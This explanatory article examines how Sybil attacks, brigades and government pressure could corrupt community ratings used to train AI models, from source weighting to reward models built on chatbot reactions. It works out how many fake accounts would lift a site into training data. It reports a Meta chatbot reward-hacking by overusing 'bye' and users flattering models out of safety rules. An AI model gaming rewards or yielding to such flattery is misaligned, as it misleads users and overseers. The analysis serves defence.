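# Fake accounts, brigades and state campaigns against the community ratings used to train AI models

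## What are community trust signals, and how do they enter a model's training?

A community trust signal is any rating, vote or reaction from many people that is used as evidence that a source, text or answer deserves trust, such as a restaurant's average star rating. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already train their models on some of these signals. Reformers want them to use more, so that the wider public, and not only the staff of a few companies, shapes what a model treats as credible. Relying on public ratings also gives influence to anyone who can create fake raters or organise real ones.

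Some signals, called *source ratings*, apply to a whole publisher or website rather than a single article. For example, readers supply a source rating when they tell a pollster how much they trust the BBC.

Manipulation takes two main forms. In a *Sybil attack*, one party controls many accounts that the system counts as separate people, as when a restaurant owner opens fifty accounts and posts a glowing review from each. A *brigade* is a group of real people who agree to vote the same way, such as members of a group chat who all give a rival café one star on the same evening. Checking that every account belongs to a different person would stop the owner but not the group chat. Either method can be used for *data poisoning*, which means placing material in a model's training data to change its behaviour.

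In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model with smaller sets of examples and judgements. Much of this later work is *preference tuning*, which trains the model to produce answers like those people rated well and unlike those they rated badly. A chatbot user who picks the better of two answers supplies data for it. Because people cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, developers often build a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict human ratings. They then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

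### Ratings of sources and the choice of websites

A developer who wanted to use source ratings in pre-training would collect pages from the web and look up the rating of the site behind each page. The developer could then drop every site below a cut-off, or draw more often on the sites with high ratings. If site *i* supplies nᵢ pages and has the rating sᵢ, the chance that the next training page comes from that site is

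pᵢ = w(sᵢ)·nᵢ / Σⱼ w(sⱼ)·nⱼ

where w is the rule that turns a rating into a weight. All the pages of a site share one rating, so a change in that rating moves all of them together, including pages that no rater ever opened. This gives an attacker a reason to prefer source ratings to votes on single articles.

Weighting training data is a documented practice, but the weights usually apply to whole collections of texts rather than to publishers. *ESLM* (2025), a paper on more efficient pre-training, lists two mixes of the same seven collections. One weights each collection equally, at about 14 per cent. The other uses weights from DoReMi, an algorithm that sets them using a small trial model, and gives Wikipedia 23 per cent and the code-sharing site GitHub less than 7. Neither set of weights comes from reader votes. The "raters" in *Meta-rater* (2025), a paper on selecting pre-training data,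 are also measures rather than people: eleven rule-based signals of language quality, eleven quality scores from models and three measures of a text's importance as data.

A search of research papers from 2025 onward found no developer that weights sources by open crowd ratings. This is weak evidence that none does, since a company can weight its data without publishing a paper about it. Based on public information, the practice is only a proposal.

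Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which could be used to train AI models, rate 24,118 web domains from 0 to 1. The fact-checking organisation gathered dozens of existing lists and converted each to that scale, giving 0 to sites on an Italian blacklist of hoaxers and 1 to the universities in the Shanghai ranking. It then averaged each domain's scores. Most of the lists come from academics, media professionals and civil society groups, but some come from Wikipedia, including editors' discussions of reliability in English, French and Swedish. Science Feedback offers the scores to public-interest projects and does not present them as training data for AI.

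A crowd of new accounts could not vote in this dataset directly. Science Feedback admits only lists that meet at least three of five conditions, including a transparent method and identifiable publishers with recognised expertise. The accounts could still influence the dataset indirectly through lists that are open to the public, such as Wikipedia's. The final score is a plain average, so if a domain appears on only two or three lists, each one heavily affects its score.

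### Votes and editors' verdicts on what to collect

Community judgement has also decided which texts enter a training set. The best-known example is WebText, which OpenAI built to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. OpenAI followed links out of Reddit, a site where users post links and vote them up or down, and kept the pages whose links had earned at least three karma, Reddit's measure of net approval. It treated the votes as a sign that people found a page worth reading, although users may vote for a link because it is funny, even if the page is unreliable. A handful of accounts could have given any link three karma, but they had little reason to try, because the votes dated from 2017 and earlier, when nobody outside OpenAI could have known they would be used this way. A developer who announced the same rule today would be telling manipulators how many votes they need to get a page into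 the training set.

Wikipedia's editors rate sources through public discussion and consensus, and the English Wikipedia has kept a public list of the results since 2018, according to the article *Perennial sources list*. Wikipedia's instructions for the list set out five statuses: generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted. The list includes only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly, so a site's absence is no indication of its quality.

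Most entries in Wikipedia's perennial sources list summarise past discussions. Deprecation is more formal. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, an editor opens a request for comment at the reliable sources noticeboard, a public discussion page, and other editors evaluate the source and determine whether there is a consensus to deprecate it. Blacklisting is a separate mechanism, mostly for spam. The software rejects an edit that contains a link to a blacklisted site, whereas an editor can still technically cite a deprecated one. A source can be both deprecated and blacklisted. The entry for Breitbart News records a 2018 request for comment and a request that same year to add the site to the spam blacklist, where it is listed because of persistent abuse. The entry for Boing Boing, a group blog, records no consensus.

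Editors' verdicts reach a model mainly through Wikipedia's articles. The verdicts influence which sources the articles rely on, and developers then train on the articles, sometimes giving them heavy weight, as in the DoReMi mix. Both steps are documented, but how much the verdicts affect a model's behaviour is a matter of inference. A developer could also use the list directly to filter web pages, though this is not a known practice and would go beyond the list's purpose. Editors do not intend it as a list of pre-approved or banned sources, and its page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, cautions that consensus can change and that context matters tremendously.

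An extra account automatically gives an attacker another vote on Reddit, but in a Wikipedia discussion it helps only if other editors believe it belongs to an independent editor with an argument worth hearing.

### Reactions to a model's answers

After a model is released, its users supply ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how a company can train on them. The researchers worked at Meta on the Meta AI chatbot, where users can hold a finger on an answer and choose a heart, the "Love" reaction. Users do this for roughly one message in a thousand. Compared with thumbs up and thumbs down, the heart correlated most strongly with people returning to the chatbot in their second week, which the researchers took as a sign of real satisfaction.

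They next built a data set of a million examples. Each held up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's answer, and a label for whether the answer had received a heart. Hearts were so rare that the team over-represented them until they made up a tenth of the data. They then trained a reward model on these examples to estimate the probability that an answer would earn a heart. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85 per cent of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

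In the last step, the reward model was used to train a larger model. The larger model produced four candidate answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the best-scoring one, with a penalty for changing too much from its original state. Two other reward models, trained on expert annotations, scored helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues gave these scores fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and gave the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then tested the three resulting chatbots on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 per cent at 0.3, the latter an increase from about 1 to 1.28 hearts per 1,000 messages.

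That result shows that reactions from an open public can change a deployed chatbot, and that popular reactions can be only loosely tied to credibility. The tuned model became warmer and more effusive, but its average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 to 1.28 at the highest weight. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to earn a heart, and the model learned to use the word more often. It appeared in 0.72 per cent of answers before tuning and in 2.8 per cent after the strongest tuning, sometimes turn after turn in a conversation that the user had not ended. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a surface feature that raises the score without improving quality. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues judged it useful mainly for tone.

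Users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when refusal is right, so the reward model learned to give proper refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples with a lightweight safety classifier, but this helped little. They then kept the adversarial examples, without major filtering, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. This may work for content that a safety model can classify as harmful. It would offer no obvious protection against a campaign of hearts for answers that favour a particular news site, because such answers are not unsafe. The training set held about 100,000 hearts, so a thousand planted ones among them would have made up one per cent of the total. The team did not test what effect a share of that size would have.

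Praise can mislead a model even without an organized campaign. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied users' replies to chatbots in two large public conversation logs. In samples of a thousand user messages, they found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than prompts drawn at random. When they read the messages, they saw that users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request. In one of the logs, many such users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used compliments as encouragement.

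Meta's work was an experiment on a live product, and Han and colleagues do not report whether the company went on to use the method routinely. The practice is harder to establish at other companies. The privacy policy of xAI, the developer of Grok, allows the company to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to develop and improve its service. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* quotes that policy and concludes that it does not directly state what role usage data play in training.

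### Rewarding what opponents both approve

A heart reaction counts the same whoever gives it, which favours the largest or best-organised group. *Reinforcement learning from community feedback* (RLCF) is a proposal to reward a model instead for output that people with opposing views rate well. It grew out of Community Notes, a system on the social network X where volunteers write short notes adding context to posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note widely only if it earns a high *bridging score*, which requires approval from people who usually disagree.

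In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that language models write notes alongside humans, while only humans rate them. Those ratings would then be used to train the models. Ordinary preference tuning often relies on a small group of paid labellers who pick the better of two answers. Under reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), a reward model would instead learn to predict how several kinds of users would rate a note. The system would combine these predicted ratings into an expected bridging score and use it as the reward. The reward would therefore be only as sound as the past ratings behind those predictions. If coordinated accounts had posed as one kind of user, the reward model would learn to predict their preferences as if they were that group's.

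Li and colleagues also warned that a model trained only to maximise the predicted score would settle on a safe, bland style, so they suggested an added reward for notes that try something new. Another risk they raised was "helpfulness hacking", in which a model may learn to write persuasive but wrong notes when rated helpfulness doesn't match accuracy.

Part of this plan has since gone into use. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated writer run by X's own team. In June 2026 it produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that raters found helpful enough to show. One of its two writing models, CN Grok, is a version of Grok post-trained on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful. A second customised model, trained on the same data, predicts whether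 a note will succeed and discards weak drafts before any human sees them. Training on a community trust signal is therefore documented in at least one live product. The description of CN Grok does not name a training algorithm or mention simulated raters of different kinds, so the model does not prove that RLCF works as Li and colleagues imagined it. Human ratings still decide which notes appear, but they now also shape the writer of later notes, so a manipulated rating can affect both.

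Since February 2026, contributors on X have been able to rate and comment on notes that Grok drafts, and Grok revises the drafts in response. This feedback changes the drafts but not the model, so it isn't training. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, counted 211,850 ratings and suggestions on 19,146 versions of these notes by early May. X evidently hopes the model will learn from the feedback too. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, on "continuous learning from community feedback".

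Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) also use the name RLCF in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, but for an experiment in which citations stand in for the community's judgment. They trained one model, the judge, on some 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had drawn more citations, then used it to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. The larger of their two main judges improved from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent accuracy. This is evidence that a model can learn a crowd's taste and pass it on to another model. It is not evidence about bridging, because the method does not check whether scholars who usually disagree both cited a paper.

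The political case for RLCF comes from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, Tang (2025) objects that a small group of researchers and executives decides what good behaviour means for systems that billions of people use. Tang argues that societies differ in their histories and values, so no small group can judge for all of them, and that social networks made the same mistake when they wrote one set of moderation rules for the whole world. Tang's remedy is "attentiveness", defined as "giving the people real, ongoing power to steer technology". In practice this would mean published rules for how models should behave, markets that let users leave with their data, and assistants that communities tune to their own norms. RLCF is part of the last proposal, as it rewards an assistant for answers that people on opposing sides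 find reasonable.

Tang's main evidence is Taiwan's response to a wave of fraudulent advertisements that used AI-generated likenesses of famous people. In 2024 the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, and 447 citizens who mirrored the population by age, education, region and occupation deliberated in groups of ten. Parliament backed the resulting laws unanimously, and by Tang's account the advertisements had gone by 2025. This supports the claim that ordinary people can settle a hard question of technology policy, but it supports open rating much less, because the organisers chose whom to invite and balanced the group. Nobody could join by opening one account or many, whereas a community's assistant that learns from whoever turns up has no such barrier.

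Tang asks for transparent logs, oversight by representative citizen bodies, and personhood credentials, which show that an account belongs to a human who holds no other such credential. Li and colleagues also want platforms to make it more likely that ratings come from unique humans, to limit the influence of any single account, and to detect accounts that coordinate.

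## How well do crowds rate news sources when nobody organises them?

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would survey its users about which news sites they trusted and show more from the sites that scored well. Critics expected partisans to ruin the ratings even without fake accounts. Two psychologists tested this, and their results remain the main evidence on how good source ratings are before anyone tries to manipulate them.

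For *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) surveyed 1,010 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 970 through Lucid, a company that supplies survey respondents. Everyone was shown the same 60 sites and said whether they recognised each one and how much they trusted it, from 1 to 5. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, a later comparison of rating systems, lists the sites as 20 mainstream outlets, 22 "hyperpartisan" sites, which cover real events with a heavy slant, and 18 "fake news" sites, which publish outright falsehoods.

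### Agreement with fact-checkers

To stop the larger party from dominating, Pennycook and Rand averaged each party's ratings separately and gave the two averages equal weight. A site's score is therefore

T = ½(D + R)

where D is its mean rating among Democrats and R its mean rating among Republicans. *Study shows audience judgments can identify online misinformation* (2019) gives the party averages from one of the surveys. The last column below applies the formula to them.

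| Kind of source | Democrats | Republicans | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News alone | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about mainstream outlets, but neither party trusted the unreliable sites. Republicans were worse at telling good sites from bad ones, mostly because they rated mainstream outlets lower. Even so, Republicans in the second survey trusted CNN slightly more than the right-wing site Breitbart, according to CJR's *New study finds trust in traditional media (mostly) transcends partisanship* (2019).

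Eight professional fact-checkers rated the same 60 sites. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the public's equal-weight scores, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In both surveys, every mainstream outlet outscored every hyperpartisan and fake news site, except for Salon, a left-leaning magazine, in the first survey.

A correlation that high can make the public's ratings look better than they are. Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren't great at judging news sources* (2019) quotes Pennycook and Rand as saying that most of the agreement came from the very low marks that both the public and the fact-checkers gave to bad sites. The two groups disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. When a list mixes well-known outlets with dubious sites, two groups of raters can agree closely overall while ranking the better outlets quite differently.

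This supports using crowd ratings to drop the worst sites from training data. It gives much less support for drawing more heavily on an outlet rated 3.1 than on one rated 2.8. Pennycook and Rand similarly proposed that Facebook penalise the least trusted sites and make little distinction among those above a threshold.

### Why familiarity made the ratings worse

Pennycook and Rand found that counting only the ratings of people who knew a site made the results much worse. Facebook planned to use this rule, according to MIT News.

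People tend to distrust news sites they have never heard of. "The default is to not trust," Rand told Nieman Lab. This default usually gives the right answer for fake and hyperpartisan sites, because most people have not heard of them. CJR reports that only about 15 per cent of participants recognised the hyperpartisan sites and 9 per cent the fake ones. Those who do know such sites often went looking for that material and liked it. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Republicans who knew the hyperpartisan sites gave them an average of 0.45, against 0.40 for mainstream outlets. Democrats who knew them gave them 0.38, against 0.57 for mainstream outlets.

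In an early draft of *Crowdsourcing Judgments of News Source Quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2018) excluded raters who did not know a site. Among the remaining raters, 30 per cent of the mainstream outlets, including the Guardian, Politico and Fox News, scored below the most trusted fake news site.

The rule would also make honest votes easier for an attacker to outnumber, because it would leave few of them. Nine per cent of a 970-person survey is fewer than ninety people, and an attacker can use fake accounts to claim to know any site.

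Counting everyone's ratings has a drawback too, because reputable outlets get low scores when few raters have heard of them. A developer who weighted training data by these scores might cut a careful local newspaper along with the hoax sites. Researchers have suggested showing raters a few of a site's articles first, or asking them to judge articles without knowing the publisher and then averaging the ratings by site.

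### Telling raters that their answers count

A person filling in an academic survey has little reason to exaggerate. But if the ratings decide what other people read, a Republican who doubts Breitbart might still give it the top rating, perhaps to offset Democrats she thinks will do the same for Daily Kos, a left-wing site. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, tested how often people do this.

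The researchers recruited 1,130 Americans through Lucid, of whom 984 finished the survey. Each participant rated 30 sites, ten of each kind, drawn at random from a list of 89. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the overall results would go to Facebook so that more users would see content from highly trusted sites. The other half served as a control group.

The message made almost no difference to the crowd's accuracy. Across both groups, mainstream outlets scored about 0.74 points higher than the other sites on the five-point scale. The gap was 0.02 points smaller among people who had read the message, which is well within the range of chance. However, the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The published standard error implies a 95 per cent range from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.08, so the message could have shrunk the gap by nearly a fifth. For the 60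 sites that fact-checkers had also rated, the public's scores correlated with theirs at 0.868 in the control group and 0.877 in the group that read the message.

Epstein and colleagues did find signs of strategic rating. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings of each site was slightly larger in the informed group (p = 0.035, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3.5 per cent of the time). They had not planned this comparison, which makes it weaker evidence. They described the effect as small, and their design could not show how many people had answered strategically.

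The wider party gap did not harm the scores because the two sides pulled in opposite directions. If Democrats raise a site's rating by some amount δ and Republicans lower it by the same amount, then

½[(D + δ) + (R − δ)] = ½(D + R)

and the score stays where it was. This protection disappears when only one side pushes. Suppose that half the Republicans in the 2019 survey had agreed to give one hyperpartisan site a 5 instead of the usual 1.8. The site's Republican average would have risen to 3.4 and its equal-weight score to 2.6, level with the average mainstream outlet. An attacker could get the same result by adding as many fake Republicans as there were real ones, which in a survey of that size means a few hundred accounts. Equal weighting prevents the larger party from outvoting the smaller one, but it does nothing about impostors inside a party.

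Epstein and colleagues recruited the participants and assigned their sites at random, so a group could not sign up together or concentrate on one target. No employer or party was paying participants to lie. The researchers acknowledged that systems open to any user, such as Reddit's votes, are vulnerable to coordinated attacks, so they favoured inviting raters, as pollsters do. They also noted that people might take their influence more seriously if the platform itself ran the survey. The experiment gives good reason to think that ordinary partisans acting alone will not ruin a source rating, but it did not test brigades or Sybil attacks.

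### When people choose what to rate

Most rating systems on the internet let people choose what to rate and are not targets of a campaign. Duncan points out in *Selective Rating* that the 2019 participants, by contrast, each had to rate all 60 sites.

Duncan ran an experiment with 1,021 people, varying which news brands they saw and whether they had to rate them. Trust in the mainstream brands fell when rating was voluntary. According to the abstract of *Selective rating*, partisans also rated more brands when the list leaned against their politics than when it matched them. One plausible explanation is that people make more effort to mark down outlets they dislike than to praise those they trust. If so, ratings on an open website would drift away from the survey results even without organised campaigns. The 0.90 correlation would then be better read as what a crowd can achieve under good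 conditions than as what to expect from an open website.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the source-rating experiments. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a paper on monitoring misinformation, still cites earlier work for the claim that lay ratings of sources track those of fact-checkers. The newer research mostly concerns individual stories, and judging a headline is a different task from judging a publisher. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 experimental articles covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and were better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. Pennycook and Rand found similar scepticism, but their surveys covered only the United States.

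Other recent papers give reasons for caution. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of Community Notes, cites a 2020 finding that crowd ratings of credibility match those of journalism experts more closely than those of science experts, so crowds may be worse at recognising unreliable medical sites than unreliable political ones. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that raters' reluctance to make an effort could undermine Community Notes. Volunteers can skip items that seem to need effort, unlike survey participants, who are paid to rate the whole list.

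### Would experts be safer?

The obvious alternative to crowd ratings is to have professionals rate the sources. NewsGuard, a company founded in 2018, employs journalists to score news sites out of 100 on nine published criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors. Fake accounts could not change those scores directly, because they would have no vote.

Kane and McCoole (2023) make the company's case in *Why the 'Wisdom of the Crowd' Can't Make Generative AI Safe from Misinformation*. They argue that people believe news that suits their politics, so a model trained on public feedback will learn their biases. They say a crowd can judge a chatbot's advice on scrambling eggs, but not its answers about whether Covid vaccines work. They cite research in which fewer than a fifth of the public could spot a false claim, and a 2021 study that found crowd-based systems were limited and inconsistent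 at identifying false news.

This evidence is more relevant to votes about answers and articles than to source ratings. The figure of a fifth describes people judging alone, while Pennycook and Rand's result depends on averaging many people, whose errors partly cancel out. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells its ratings to AI developers, and Kane and McCoole end by inviting developers to get in touch. This does not make them wrong, and *Friends as Sensors* cites research that found NewsGuard's ratings stable over time and consistent with those of other expert raters. Experts can also cover sources more easily than articles, because there are far fewer sources.

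A small group of experts has a different weakness, because an opponent knows exactly whom to pressure. NewsGuard is a documented case. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator, demanded company records going back to 2018. That September the FTC approved a merger between two advertising giants, Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that the new company not use services that rate news sites, according to WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026). NewsGuard says the condition has cost it business, and that Newsmax, a pro-Trump broadcaster whose website it scored at 20, had repeatedly urged Republican lawmakers and regulators to act against it. In a court complaint filed in February 2026, NewsGuard's lawyers described the demand for records as designed to "burden and bleed" the company.

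The FTC refused to cancel its demand and denied that it was retaliating against protected speech. In April 2026 it accused three other advertising groups of colluding on a common standard for "misinformation", and alleged that firms like NewsGuard had used the label to cut off money from disfavoured political views, according to its announcement. The three groups agreed to settle on terms similar to Omnicom's. Two days later the FTC withdrew its demand, after NewsGuard had handed over more than 40,000 pages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). The merger condition remains in dispute. Appeal judges heard the case on 6 October 2026 and questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

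None of these reports describes NewsGuard changing a score, so they are evidence that an expert rater was pressured, but not that it gave in. The pressure was applied through the company's customers, and the orders bind advertising firms, not AI developers. But a government could use the same method to influence what a model learns, without any fake accounts. A developer could reduce that risk by combining many experts' lists, as Science Feedback does, so that no single company's scores determine the result.

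## Why are fake identities so hard to rule out, and what do they buy?

Companies recruited the participants in Pennycook and Rand's surveys. An open rating system has no list of recruits, so its operator sees only accounts and has to work out from their behaviour whether two accounts belong to different people.

*The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur at Microsoft Research, explained why fake identities are so hard to rule out and introduced the name for attacks that use them. It concerns peer-to-peer networks, where computers share storage or work without a central server. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several machines in case one of them is hostile. The copies give no protection if one attacker is posing as all the machines.

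Douceur assumed that participants know each other only through messages on a shared network, and that no authority vouches for anyone. The other assumptions favour the defender, because every message arrives and nobody can forge another participant's signature. Under these assumptions, two strangers can prove they are separate participants only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute.

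Puzzles of this kind are a poor test of identity. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If an old phone must be able to pass the test, someone with a server as powerful as 500 of those phones can pass 500 times. The tests must also take place simultaneously, because otherwise an attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and create any number of identities. Storage is a partial exception, because a tester can keep asking for random pieces of data that each participant has agreed to hold. However, honest participants then have to give up most of their disk space.

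The network could instead admit any newcomer whom *q* members vouch for. A group of *q* attackers can then vouch for as many fake identities as it likes, and so can a smaller group with enough computing power to pass as *q* members. Even a single weak attacker can gain extra identities if honest members run their tests at different times. With 200 honest members and a requirement that ten vouch for each newcomer, that attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 20.

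Douceur concluded that a network without a central authority can keep out fake identities, or Sybils, only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test one another at the same time, and each identity must be vouched for by more participants than there are attackers. He proved the limits on each method, but his claim that no large system can meet these conditions is a judgement, though it is hard to dispute when phones and data centres share a network.

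The argument shows that a website needs evidence from outside the stream of clicks and messages, such as a passport. It does not show that the website must fail, because a site that issues accounts is already a central authority. Many systems rely on outside evidence without acknowledging it. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the body that allocates them. A site that asks for a phone number depends on phone companies in the same way. *The Sybil Attack* also leaves the hardest step, ensuring that each person receives just one certificate, to the authority. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur proved that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybils completely, but gave no method for this step. In practice, identity checks add to the cost of each extra account.

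### What 81 accounts can do

Suppose that 200 honest people rate a website from 0 to 1. Of these, 150 give it 0.1 and 50 give it 0.9, so the mean is 0.30. A developer trains only on sites that score above 0.5. An attacker opens *f* accounts and has each of them give the site a 1. The site gets in when

(60 + f) / (200 + f) > 0.5

where 60 is the sum of the honest ratings. This happens once *f* exceeds 80. With 81 fake accounts, the attacker brings every page on the site into the training data, although three-quarters of the honest raters distrust it.

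The developer could switch to the median, the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted. An extreme vote then counts no more than a mild one. With 99 fakes, the median is still 0.1, while the mean has reached 0.53. But with 101 fakes, the median jumps to 0.9. The attacker needs a quarter more accounts but gets a higher score.

If *n* honest raters have a mean of *m* and the cut-off is *t*, the attacker needs more than n(t − m)/(1 − t) fakes to push the overall mean past the cut-off. To push the median past it, the attacker needs more fakes than the honest majority's lead, which in this example is 150 − 50 = 100. The next table applies both rules to three crowds.

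| Honest raters | Fakes needed to lift the mean above 0.5 | Fakes needed to lift the median above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (150 give 0.1, 50 give 0.9) | 81 | 101 |
| 20 (15 give 0.1, 5 give 0.9) | 9 | 11 |
| 200 (105 give 0.1, 95 give 0.9) | 9 | 11 |

It takes about a tenth as many fake raters to manipulate the score of a source with 20 raters as one with 200, so obscure sites, which make up most websites, are the easiest targets. Famous but divisive sites can be just as easy, as the last row shows, because their honest ratings nearly cancel out.

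The median does not always take more fakes to beat than the mean. If the developer sets the cut-off at 0.8, the attacker needs 501 fakes to beat the mean but still only 101 to beat the median, because the 50 honest admirers have already rated the site 0.9. In this example, the median is safer only for cut-offs below about 0.53.

These figures assume that the attacker knows roughly how the honest raters voted and that no more honest raters vote in response. An attacker who was unsure would open some extra accounts.

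### Rules that treat all accounts alike

A cleverer formula would have the same problem. Suppose the attacker mirrors the honest ratings, using 150 fake accounts that rate the site 0.9 and 50 that rate it 0.1. The system then has 200 ratings of each kind and can't tell from them which accounts belong to real people. Any formula that treats all accounts alike, and high and low ratings alike, must score the site exactly in the middle.

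Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved a related result for systems in which accounts rate one another. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), set out the premises. Each account can declare how much it trusts any other, and a rule turns all these declarations into a score for each account. The rule is *symmetric* if only the pattern of trust matters, so that two accounts that swapped places in the pattern would also swap scores. An attacker may open extra accounts, have them praise one another, and divide the trust given by outsiders among them, but cannot increase that outside trust. The rule protects rankings if the attacker cannot use these methods to catch up with anyone who previously ranked higher.

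No symmetric rule can stop an attacker from gaining through fake accounts. The attacker can copy the entire network in fake accounts, with every declaration of trust in the same place. Because the two halves are identical, a symmetric rule must give each fake the same score as its original, so the attacker now controls a copy of the most trusted account in the network. Loiseau adds the stronger result that every symmetric rule fails on some network even when the attacker can open only one extra account. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, is symmetric and so fails too.

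The theorem assumes that the rule ranks some accounts above others. A rule that gives every account the same score is safe, because no account can overtake another, but it carries no information.

### Measuring trust from a starting point

Cheng and Friedman also showed that a rule can resist Sybils if it abandons symmetry and measures every account's standing from one that the operator trusts. One such rule, max-flow, treats each declaration of trust as a pipe and scores an account by how much water could reach it from the trusted account. Suppose honest people have given an attacker two units of trust. The attacker can open a thousand accounts and join them with pipes of any width, but none of them can score more than 2, because all their water has to come through the pipes from honest people.

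Researchers disagree about whether max-flow also protects rankings. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) say in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that it does, and Loiseau says that it does not. A small example supports Loiseau if attackers may also withdraw trust from others. Suppose the starting account trusts Ana for 2 and Ben for 1, and Ana trusts Ben for 2. Ben scores 3 and Ana scores 2. If Ana withdraws her trust, Ben's score falls to 1 and she overtakes him without opening a fake account. Loiseau says that PathRank, another rule with a starting point, protects both scores and rankings.

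Max-flow causes a more serious problem in a system for rating news sources. Stannat and colleagues point out that even if no fake scores higher than the attacker, the fakes' combined score can grow without limit. If the thousand fakes each score 2, and the system weights every vote by the voter's score, the attacker can cast votes with a total weight of 2,000 from only two units of trust. A safe voting system would have to cap the combined weight of all the votes that come through the same two units.

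Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tested rules with a starting point on 66 million payments in a marketplace where AI programs buy online services. Ranking sellers by their number of customers is easy to exploit, because a seller can pay itself from many accounts and lose only the transaction fees. The researchers instead traced trust outwards from each buyer's own past payments, through other customers of the same sellers. Many sellers could tie at the maximum score under strict max-flow, so the researchers loosened the rule to break ties. For 23.6 per cent of buyers, the best loosened version ranked the seller they turned to next first, compared with 3.7 per cent for the customer count. A simulated attacker could manipulate this version only by spending a fifth as much as the buyers had spent.

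So a rule can be harder to cheat and still be useful. But the price of an attack would not carry over to source ratings, because clicking a trust button is free, unlike making a payment. Ramji and colleagues also assumed that the attacker owned none of the sellers a buyer already paid. If a starting point's contacts are dishonest, the method passes on their influence.

Somebody also has to choose whose trust the system starts from. Each buyer in a marketplace can start from their own, but a developer who trains one model for everyone has to make a single choice, which brings back Tang's objection to letting a small group decide. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites earlier work that describes the choice as a balance between the tyranny of the majority, when everyone shares one ranking, and echo chambers, when each person has their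 own. Prost also recalls that honest newcomers are at a disadvantage when new names are free. Anyone with a bad record can return under another name, so a careful system has to distrust every new arrival. An ordinary reader's first rating of a source would then count for very little.

### When every account belongs to a real person

If the operator discovers that one person owns the 81 accounts in the example and counts them as one vote, the site's mean drops back to 0.30. But even a perfect identity check leaves the mean above 0.5 if the accounts belong to a brigade of 81 people.

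*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) states this limit exactly for AI programs that pay invoices and must decide which documents to believe. If each authenticated party has one vote, an attacker who controls *k* parties has at most *k* votes, however many documents those parties issue. But the correct answer is certain to win only if there are more than 2*k* parties in total, so honest parties must outnumber corrupt ones. The paper assumes that authentication works and does not provide a way to achieve it.

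Their honest parties also all report the same true value, whereas honest raters disagree about news sources. If all 200 raters in the example had given the site 0.1, a brigade would have needed 201 people to swing the median. Because 50 raters disagreed, it needed only 101.

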